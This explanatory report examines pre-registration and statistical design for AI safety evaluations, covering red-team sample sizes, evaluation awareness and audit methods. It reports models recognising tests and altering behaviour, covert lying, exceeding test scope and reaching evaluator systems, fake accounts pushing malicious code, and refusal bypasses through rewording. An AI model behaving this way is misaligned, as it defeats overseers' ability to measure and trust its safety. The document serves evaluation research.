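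It also requires a control. A defence can pass only if the strongest attack, over at least three runs, recovers at most one percentage point more text than a simple guess would. The same kind of attack must also have succeeded against an undefended system. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient evidence", which prevents a developer from passing by using a broken attack. Politis and Pappas state that they fixed these rules before testing defences. They also admit that because the control uses an upper limit on the attack's success, even a useless attack could qualify when there is very little data.

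Their experiments show why the labels have to describe the attacker and the data in detail. In one test with the small language model GPT-2, an attacker who saw only the numbers sent to the server recovered 94.2% of the tokens (words or parts of words) and 13.7% of the documents in full. An attacker who also saw the signals that the server returned during training recovered 97.4% of the tokens and 37.8% of the documents. The researchers had required in advance that the gain in token recovery exceed two percentage points, and its 95% interval was 2.7 to 3.6 points.

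The share of tokens recovered also depended on the type of text. A simpler attack recovered 63% of tokens from Wikipedia articles and 100% from artificial clinical notes that followed a template. A developer that tested the attack only on Wikipedia text could label it "covered" and still know little about how well it works on clinical notes.

### Audits and proofs

An audit can only establish a lower bound on ε. Suppose a second audit of the hospital's model had found only that ε is at least 0.2. The true ε could be 1, as claimed, but it could also be 10, which a better attack would have shown. The auditor should report that the registered attacks found no violation, not that the audit confirmed the claim.

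A correct proof of differential privacy sets an upper limit on ε for every attack, including those nobody has invented, and for every data set and record. No number of successful tests can establish such a limit. But the proof applies to the method as written, and the hospital's code may differ from it, for example by adding too little noise or sampling the records wrongly. Audits have found such errors, so an audit is worth running even when the proof is sound.

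The guarantee also applies only to the unit named in the definition, such as a single record. If ε = 1 for each record and a patient has ten records, applying the inequality ten times gives a limit of ε = 10 for that patient. The hospital should therefore register whether its claim is about a record or a person.

A valid proof may also guarantee almost nothing. The DP-SGD models that Aerni and his co-authors tuned for high accuracy could have an ε above 100 million, which is too large to give any meaningful guarantee, yet they withstood the attacks better than any of the five other defences. A developer could truthfully advertise such a model as "differentially private", so the protocol should state the ε and δ that the developer claims. Readers can then work out what an attacker could still do.

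## Whether pre-registration changes results, and how far AI evaluation has adopted it

The four commitments take time and effort, so developers can reasonably ask whether they change results. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers have used public registries for much longer.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) examined large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

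The US public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. The later trials had named their primary outcome there, so anyone could check whether investigators had switched to a different one. Of these 25 trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, which is not far below the earlier rate.

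The study can't establish that registration caused the drop, because it compares two periods and much else changed between them. Standard care improved, for example, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, and journals tightened their reporting rules. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and co-funding by drug companies made no difference. But some of the trials published soon after 2000 had enrolled their first patients before the registry opened, so registration did not constrain them from the start. Registration probably explains part of the drop, but these 55 trials can't show how much.

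### Registered trials that still switched outcomes

Registration does little if nobody compares the report with the plan. In a project called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They checked each report against the pre-trial protocol, or against the registry entry if no such protocol was public.

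On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added about five new outcomes each without declaring them. The team judged that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. Some journals published all the letters they received, and others published none.

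*COMPare* shows that outcome switching can remain common even at journals that have endorsed rules against it. It can't show how registration affects results, because it had no unregistered trials for comparison. Some editors disputed the team's method, partly because registry entries are often brief and may not match the full protocol. Their complaint is fair, since only 29 of the trials had a public pre-trial protocol. It is also a good reason for AI evaluators to register the whole protocol instead of a summary.

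### Registered reports in psychology

Psychologists have a stricter form of pre-registration, the registered report. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the results whatever they are. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

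The 41 replications of earlier work among the 71 registered reports don't explain most of the gap, since only half of the 30 reports that tested new ideas found support. Researchers may still choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. The format also combines a fixed plan with guaranteed publication, so the comparison can't separate their effects. An AI evaluator that wanted the same protection would need both a registered protocol and a binding agreement to publish the verdict, even if the system failed.

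Evidence on pre-registration without guaranteed publication is more mixed. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) found a median correlation of 0.16 in pre-registered studies and 0.36 in others. *Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar ones that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. The second comparison is probably fairer because the studies were matched. Pre-registration alone may therefore change results much less than pre-registration with guaranteed publication.

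A study that seemed to strongly support pre-registration was withdrawn because of its claims to have been pre-registered. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023), Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues described how four laboratories had tested 16 new findings and then repeated each other's experiments. About 86% of the replications succeeded, which they attributed to careful methods, including large samples, openly shared materials and pre-registration.

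Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer questioned this account, and *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The researchers had pre-registered the individual experiments but not the analysis behind the headline claim, which the paper described as pre-registered. The editors also found that the researchers had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The researchers accepted that their statements about pre-registration were wrong but disputed the other criticisms.

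The retraction doesn't show that pre-registration fails. Even without the retraction, the paper could not have isolated the effect of pre-registration, because all four laboratories used all the practices at once and there was no comparison group. A developer could easily repeat the paper's mistake in a safety evaluation by registering a separate test for each adversary class, deciding afterwards how to combine the results, and describing the combined figure as "pre-registered".

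### Registering before the next model exists

Experiments on language models give researchers even more freedom, because another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether models show anchoring, a tendency for estimates to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying choices such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and presented their results as confirming each other.

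Ordinary pre-registration is weak in AI evaluation because researchers can try everything on an existing model before registering. Vaccaro therefore proposes a form on which researchers report how many prompts and models they have already tried. The form is easy to fill in honestly, but nobody can check whether the answers are true.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes registering a test for a model that hasn't been released yet, so that researchers can't tune their prompts to it. They settle their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the test on the first qualifying model released. The method doesn't depend on researchers being honest about earlier attempts.

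The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so the researchers took the correct share to be 0%. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time, so an apparent improvement on that day would be false.

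The researchers tried 11 configurations on each task. Some used leading instructions or worked examples, and others changed the randomness setting or gave the model ten items at once. A configuration produced a false finding if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. The researchers then checked whether each configuration that produced a false finding also did so on the next model.

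| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False findings across all models | 23 | 44 |
| Did not carry over to the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Carried over to the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| False findings on the next model when the configuration had given none on the previous one | 16 of 163 (10%) | 31 of 129 (24%) |

The last row, calculated from the paper's full table of results, helps to explain the others. In the diary task, a configuration that had worked on one model was barely more likely to work on the next than one that had not, so searching for a favourable configuration gained the researcher almost nothing once the model changed. In the review task, searching still helped, raising the chance of a false finding from 10% to 26%. But without the commitment, a researcher who had found a favourable configuration could have reported it straight away.

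The 53% threshold is low for a sample of 100. A model answering by coin toss would reach it about 31% of the time, so many of the 44 false findings may be due to chance. According to the paper, a conventional significance test would require 59%, and only two of the 44 reached that. The diary result is therefore better evidence about small chance deviations than about strong manipulation.

A researcher seeking a false finding could do somewhat better than choosing a configuration at random. In the diary task, ten of the twelve false findings that carried over came from just two configurations, one with worked examples and one with less varied sampling. The researchers tested two strategies for choosing which configuration to register: the one with the highest score on the latest model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. With either strategy, at least 60% of false findings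 still failed to carry over. The researchers also built versions of the diary data with real effects, and the method detected these about as often as a repeat on the same model did.

### The rule for eligible models

The researchers then followed their own method. Their registered rule admitted general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. It excluded small and specialised versions, as well as the results of any model if more than half of its answers were unusable.

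The first eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days after the registration. Seven configurations had produced false findings on GPT 5.4, the model just before it, and only one did so again on Grok 4.20. The share that failed to carry over was therefore six of seven, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 97%.

The paper discloses a small departure from the plan in this comparison. GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of earlier models, although it had come out shortly before the registration. The departure did not make the result look better. Five configurations had produced false findings on GPT 5.3, the model before GPT 5.4, and none of them did so on Grok 4.20.

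The rule about eligible models matters because the choice of model can determine the result. Across both tasks, the six later models each had between zero and five configurations that produced false findings. Grok 4.20 had five, so a researcher who waited for it without committing to a configuration could have searched again and found one. Using a newer model therefore does not replace registration.

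The wait is fairly short at the current pace of releases. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days. Limiting the rule to one company would lengthen the wait and seems to give less protection, although at least half of the false findings still failed to carry over within each company.

### Why a safety verdict needs a different design

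In these tasks, researchers use the model to study something else, such as peer reviews or diets, and another good model should give a similar answer. A safety evaluation tests the model itself. If the safeguard in the running example fails its test, a pass by next month's model doesn't make the current one safe to sell.

Configurations often fail to carry over between models, which is also a problem in a security test. This failure blocks a researcher whose prompt works on only one model, even though a real attacker needs to break only one. Prompts tuned on older models and then frozen would probably miss attacks that work on the new model, which is another reason to register the search procedure rather than the prompts.

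Evaluators can adopt part of pre-registration by registering their protocol before they get access to the model. An outside evaluator could commit to its adversary classes, scoring rule and pass threshold while the developer is still training the model. The evaluator then couldn't tailor those choices to the model, though it would still need fresh test requests in case the developer had tested privately.

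The same method could apply to a judge model. An evaluator could register that the next eligible model will score the replies, so that nobody can choose a judge for its leniency. Because nobody would know that judge's error rates in advance, the evaluator would have to check it against human labels before trusting its verdict, with a registered rule for rejecting a bad judge.

### PREP-Eval's two registrations

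*PREP-Eval*, by Carro and colleagues, offers the most detailed procedure for pre-registering AI evaluations. The procedure has six phases, adapted from a standard method for data-mining projects, and two of its steps involve a registry.

The first is step 3.2. After setting their goals, choosing their methods and planning the work, the evaluators submit the whole plan to a repository that records the date and lets others comment. In the running example, the developer would file its adversary classes, decision rule, timeline and budget, and explain its choices.

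The evaluators then collect data, analyze it and draw conclusions. At step 6.4, they write a final report, explain every deviation from the original plan, and file the report alongside the plan so that readers can compare the two. Carro and colleagues call these two steps the desirable minimum, and suggest that teams that often revise their plans could also keep every version in a system such as GitHub.

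*PREP-Eval* allows more changes after registration than a pass-or-fail safety test should. In phase 4, evaluators run pilot tests and adjust the protocol if they find problems. In phase 5, they take a first look at the data and may adjust the analysis plan if they see unexpected patterns. These changes are sensible in research that aims to understand a system, but in a safety test, a developer could look at the 38 successes by fine-tuning attackers, change the analysis so that the safeguard passes, and explain the change at step 6.4 without breaking the procedure. A pass-or-fail test that uses *PREP-Eval* therefore also needs the rule that the original analysis decides the verdict.

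The paper applies the procedure to six cases, including a red-team test of the language model GPT-3. Five are existing studies that the paper fits into the new format after the fact, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show how to fill in the documents, but not whether registration would have changed any results.

### What official and expert guidance asks for

Several expert groups recommend pre-registration but give little detail. According to Carro and colleagues, one earlier set of recommendations describes it as a gold standard for evaluation design, and another makes a similar proposal for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Carro and colleagues also report that the UK's AI Security Institute uses pre-registration to speed up evaluations while maintaining their quality. Approving plans before work on a model begins presumably saves time because staff don't have to argue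 about methods during a short period of access.

The institute's approach also appears in guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Singapore. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, is meant for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It mentions pre-registration only in its glossary, as something "considered best practice". Under the glossary's definition, the experiments and even draft reports of the results are reviewed and approved before the evaluators start setting up the model.

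That definition does not require a public registry, an independent timestamp or a hash, so an organisation could satisfy it with an internal document it never shares. Such a document would still help honest evaluators avoid fooling themselves, but outsiders could not check the plan.

The main text of the guidance recommends a different way to address the same problem, which is to split the test questions into three separate sets. Evaluators use a handful of questions to explore, about 70–80% to tune their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. The guidance also advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. NAAIMES describes tuning on the data used for the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

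Holding back questions prevents evaluators from fitting their settings to the final test, but it does not commit them in advance to a threshold or a list of attackers. It also leaves fewer requests for the final test. If the evaluator in the running example had 200 requests and kept 60 for the final test, with one attempt at each, they could show with 95% confidence that a class's rate was below 5% only if every attack failed. With 40 requests, even that would not be enough. NAAIMES presents its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a safety evaluator would probably do better to write new requests for the final test.

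The guidance excludes red-team tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. It therefore doesn't cover the running example, although its advice on records and scoring would still be useful there.

The US government's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, has a similarly narrow scope. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary and covers automated benchmark tests. Its sections deal with setting objectives, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST expects to publish voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later. NAAIMES builds on the draft and takes three of its own design principles from it: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

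*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that outside auditors use deep access to confidential information to verify developers' safety claims at several levels of assurance. Such access would make pre-registration more useful, because an auditor who can read internal logs can look for tests that the developer ran but didn't register. Pre-registration would also limit the auditor's freedom to choose convenient criteria.

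The research paper *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the recommendation that best fits red-teaming. It recommends that evaluators register the categories of harm, the failure rates they want to be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before anyone decides whether to release the system. This adds to the four commitments because an evaluator that registers the smallest failure rate it can detect has to consider whether the test is large enough. The paper also argues that no reform of methods removes the conflict of interest when developers test their own systems, so it calls for independent evaluation.

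### How many evaluators have adopted it

*Evaluation Cards*, the largest published count of pre-registration in AI evaluation, compiles public information on 635 benchmarks and about 100,000 reported results. Its field for a pre-registration link is empty for every benchmark.

The zero means that these public records don't link results to registered plans, so a reader who wants to compare the two has to search elsewhere. Evaluations may still have been pre-registered without appearing here, because the platform fills most of its fields automatically from other databases, whose published formats have no place for such a link. A pre-registration also usually belongs to one particular test rather than to a benchmark, which is a set of questions that many people use.

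Other figures from the same project suggest that most evaluators are far from publishing a full protocol. For 96.5% of results, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Reports of AI agent tests never included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers gave none.

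Individual researchers have gone further, and their papers show how much the quality of registration varies. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) studies how the rules of a test can change the ranking of models. Its plan has a SHA-256 hash and was frozen at 14:59 on 3 October 2026, and a log records the time of every later change. For one set of training runs, the plan lists three as run before the freeze and ten as added afterwards, so readers can treat the three early runs with more caution.

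*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, registered its protocol on OSF and lists its deviations. It states that it registered the protocol before the preprint appeared, but to judge the registration, readers need to compare its date with the date the researchers first saw the data.

Both papers, like Gringras's pre-registered study of scaffolds, concern research claims. The researchers could publish whatever they found without delaying a product. A developer about to release a model has more to lose from a failed test, so adoption by researchers is only weak evidence that companies will adopt pre-registration too.

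### Time, rigidity and duplication

Writing a full protocol takes time at the start of an evaluation. Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators have to make most of these decisions anyway, and that it is cheaper to discover a missing test or a sample that is too small before collecting expensive data. But they accept that *PREP-Eval* takes more resources than writing a report at the end, because evaluators must keep records throughout.

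Competing developers release models so often that a month of public comment on each protocol could let a rival release first. The four companies in the study of future models released 20 eligible models in less than ten months, or about one every 15 days. A developer could reduce the delay by registering a standard protocol once and reusing it, with new requests and a short list of changes for each model. Critics would then have to review only the changes.

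Some work is too urgent to pre-register. If users discover a dangerous jailbreak, the developer should test a fix straight away and document the test as exploratory. Carro and colleagues say their procedure may be counterproductive on very short timelines, in purely exploratory work, and in routine tests whose methods and criteria are already standard. They recommend it mainly where others will rely on the result as evidence, such as in an audit.

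Rigidity is a more serious worry for red teams, which need the freedom to follow up surprises. Carro and colleagues consider this objection unfounded, since evaluators may still deviate and explore openly. But the rule against dropping an adversary class will sometimes force an evaluator to keep a badly chosen one. In the running example, fine-tuning attackers might turn out to have used a service that the developer was about to close. The developer would still fail the registered test and have to register a new one with a narrower claim. This could take several weeks, even if everyone agreed that the original class no longer mattered.

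Duplication, the assurance firm's objection to PRML, is the easiest drawback to avoid. Rewriting a signed plan's criteria in a registry's format would add work, and the two versions might not match. The firm could instead hash the signed plan, get an independent timestamp for the hash and publish it, which takes a few minutes. If the developer later advertises the result publicly, the signed plan should also be public, with any dangerous material removed.

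## What a passed pre-registered evaluation does and does not show

Suppose the developer in the running example repairs the safeguard and registers a new test with the same four adversary classes. The developer posts the protocol with an independent timestamp and follows it exactly, and all 200 attempts in each class fail. The safeguard passes, and nobody chose the threshold or the attackers to suit the result.

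The true success rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound for each class is about 1.5%, below the 5% threshold, but if attackers made 100,000 attempts a month, a 1% success rate would mean 1,000 successes.

### How much a clean result should change a reader's mind

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur works out how strongly a clean result, one in which no attack succeeds, counts as evidence of safety. The calculation compares two possible systems. The riskier one produces harm at a rate p and the safer one at a lower rate rp. Kaur usually sets r to 0.5, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n for the riskier system and (1 − rp)^n for the safer one. Dividing the first of these by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

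Λ₀ = ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp))^n.

After a clean result, a reader multiplies their prior odds that the system is the riskier one by the likelihood ratio Λ₀. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a reader thinks a system is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on all 520 prompts is about 0.07 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it should reduce the reader's probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44%.

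To find how many attempts a test needs, the evaluator chooses a target ratio τ and solves for n:

n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)).

For rare harms this is roughly −ln τ ÷ (p(1 − r)), so a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many attempts. The target should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, τ is 0.01.

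A simpler standard is the chance of false certification, meaning the chance that a system with harm rate p produces a clean result. At a harm rate of 1%, this chance falls just below 5% after 299 attempts (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%). At a harm rate of 0.1%, a system would get through 520 prompts without a harmful reply 59.4% of the time. The chance that a system with a clean result is unsafe is a different figure, because it also depends on what the reader believed before the evaluation.

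The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of clean attempts that each standard requires, with r at 0.5 where it matters.

| Standard | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the riskier system | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
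| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent attempts, a clean result can halve the odds only for harm rates above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below that rate, evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because the true rates are largely unmeasured.

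The boundary depends on debatable choices. The limit of 100,000 is a judgement about cost. Comparing the riskier system with one that never causes harm would halve the boundary. A stricter scoring rule would count more replies as harmful and raise the measured rate, but the claim would then be about a broader kind of harm.

Kaur also defends benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful reply, by a factor of 1.4 on a logarithmic scale. Even one harmful reply would favour the safer system, because the riskier one would produce about five. Below a harm rate of about 0.13%, a single harmful reply is stronger evidence than a clean result.

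### What a failed attack campaign proves

Adaptive attackers don't draw prompts from a fixed list, so Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the probabilities that a whole attack campaign succeeds: q₁ against an unsafe system and q₀ against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is ((1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀))^n.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold (0.1 ÷ 0.9). A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems and still breaks 90% of unsafe ones, five failures provide less evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. If it breaks both kinds equally often, its failure provides no evidence either way.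 A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a good test.

To estimate q₁, evaluators can run the campaign against a positive control, a model already known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable. In the running example, the old safeguard is a convenient positive control because the fine-tuning attackers broke it in 38 of 200 attempts. If they still break it at about that rate but fail against the new version, faulty attack software is unlikely to explain the failure.

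The evaluator must count each campaign as one trial, not each prompt. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each to the last reply, has completed one trial. In the example, the search software sends 500 queries per run, so a developer that counted each query as a trial could report 200 unsuccessful runs as 100,000 unsuccessful trials.

### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but many benchmarks consist of variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between replies to prompts from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent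 ones. With 25 prompts per template and the same correlation, they are equivalent to about 153. The correction is approximate, but related prompts always make an unsafe system more likely to produce a clean result.

Evaluators can also lose information when they sample several replies to each prompt but report results only by prompt. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five replies per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. As Kaur points out, users receive individual replies, so the share of harmful replies matters most to them, and it can't be calculated from the published figures. A protocol should therefore fix the unit of analysis, the number of replies per prompt and the correction for related prompts.

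### Missing attackers and badly chosen tests

The new pass covers four adversary classes. An attacker who hides instructions in a document the model reads belongs to none of them, so the 800 failed attempts provide little evidence about that attack. Readers can notice the omission because the list is public, but registration doesn't ensure that the list is complete.

The requests may also be unlike those that real attackers make. A clean result puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for the kind of request in the test. The model might refuse everything on the evaluator's list but comply with a type of request that the list hardly covers. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions.

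That comparison covers only ordinary use, and a good attack benchmark might look nothing like it. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether the benchmarks resemble them, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Meanwhile, evaluators can include reworded requests, because putting a request in the past tense or another language has gotten past some models' refusals. If a model refuses familiar wordings much more often than unfamiliar ones, that suggests it has learned to refuse certain phrases.

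### A different model, or no test at all

A pass applies only to the tested version, and the developer can change the model, its standing instructions or its filters afterwards. The tested version can also have fewer safeguards than the released one. AISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. This is serious evidence about the model, but it does not show how often a product with safeguards would do the same.

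A dishonest developer could register a sound protocol, with a genuine hash and timestamp, then wait a week and report no successes in 800 attempts without running the test. If someone asked for transcripts, the developer could use a language model to write 800 plausible refusals in a few minutes.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an honest test of the right model can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its pre-release tests of models. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2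 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as usual. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, recognition of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company published little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

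In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions such as lying or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warned that the models' growing awareness of tests might have distorted the results. Recognising the test had made the models look safer. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reported that covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about testing from the models' reasoning and decreased when they added such thoughts.

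Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite in November 2026, when they compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models often guessed wrongly what the test was measuring. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but 22.8% when they thought they had to resist malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only approximately, but the study suggests that evaluators can't assume a model always scores better when it recognizes a test.

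In the running example, suppose the model classifies 95% of the attempts as tests and refuses them all, but complies with 20% of those it classifies as real. About 1% of the attempts in the test will succeed, and a class with that success rate passes at the first look about 95% of the time. Outside the test, attacks that the model classifies as real will succeed 20% of the time. Running more attempts wouldn't help, because the same reaction affects nearly all of them, so they are no longer independent evidence.

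Evaluators disagree about how to interpret such results even when they evaluate the same model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI differed on whether better training or awareness of the test explained why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, but qualified this result because some models could recognise tests or refused tasks, which left them no chance to sabotage those tasks.

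To check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, a protocol can have the evaluator run the same attacks with and without obvious signs of a test, and treat the result as inconclusive if the rates differ by more than a registered margin. Counting how often the model mentions testing is less reliable, because AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluations which only observe a model's outputs are losing value for this reason, and that evaluators need deeper access.

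### Raw logs and independent reruns

Publishing or depositing the raw logs makes it harder to fabricate a test and easier to find honest mistakes. In one AISI test of hacking ability, a misconfiguration had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The score alone would have shown only a failure. Preparing logs for outsiders can also be useful in itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the transcripts missing from the company's July search for incidents were discovered while it was assembling files for METR, a non-profit evaluator.

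An independent rerun is stronger evidence than logs, which come from whoever ran the original test. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the findings. A rerun of a registered protocol would go further, because the second evaluator would use the same attackers and decision rule with new requests.

Two honest runs of the same evaluation will rarely give identical results. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026), a study of a memory system for chatbots, repeated unchanged requests with the same random seed and found that 1.5% to 2.3% of the right-or-wrong labels changed. In a class with 200 attempts, that would be three to five labels, enough to turn a pass into an inconclusive result. The variation is larger with new requests. A class with a true success rate of 2% will usually have between one and eight successes in 200 attempts.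 The protocol should therefore state in advance how large a difference would cast doubt on the original result.

Yadav also published signed files that let others inspect the evidence given to the model, but kept private the software that selected that evidence. Outsiders could therefore repeat the last step of the experiment, but not the whole experiment.

### Hardware attestation

The method that Imamura proposes for auditing secret software also works for secret models. It relies on processors that sign a statement of what they ran in their protected area. For a safety test, it could work as follows:

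1. The evaluator publishes the testing program, so anyone can compute its hash.
2. The processor hashes the program as it loads it into the protected area.
3. The program hashes the model's weights, runs the test and produces a verdict.
4. The processor signs a certificate that ties the program, the weights, the test settings and the verdict together.
5. When the developer later offers the model to customers, an open-source server hashes the weights it has loaded, and customers compare this hash with the certificate.

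If the hardware is sound, the certificate proves that the test ran on those weights, and the last step reveals whether the developer is selling a different model. But the certificate doesn't rule out selective disclosure, and it covers a model's instructions and filters only if the server measures those too. Attackers who fine-tune a model create new weights with every attempt, so the testing program would have to do the fine-tuning itself.

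The hardware can also be compromised. Imamura cites an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the signing keys from current processors, which a cheat could then use to forge certificates. The attack requires physical access, so he recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the machine. His working prototype checks a short Python program for security flaws, a much smaller task than running thousands of attacks on a large language model.

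The testing software needs scrutiny too. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them. A processor would still sign the output of a program that one of those models had sabotaged.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, can replace special hardware. The secret-model audits that Luck and colleagues attacked used such proofs. The attack worked without breaking the cryptography, because the company only had to craft its training data to suit a known test set. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data didn't detect the attack, and similar attacks worked against audits of fairness and differential privacy.

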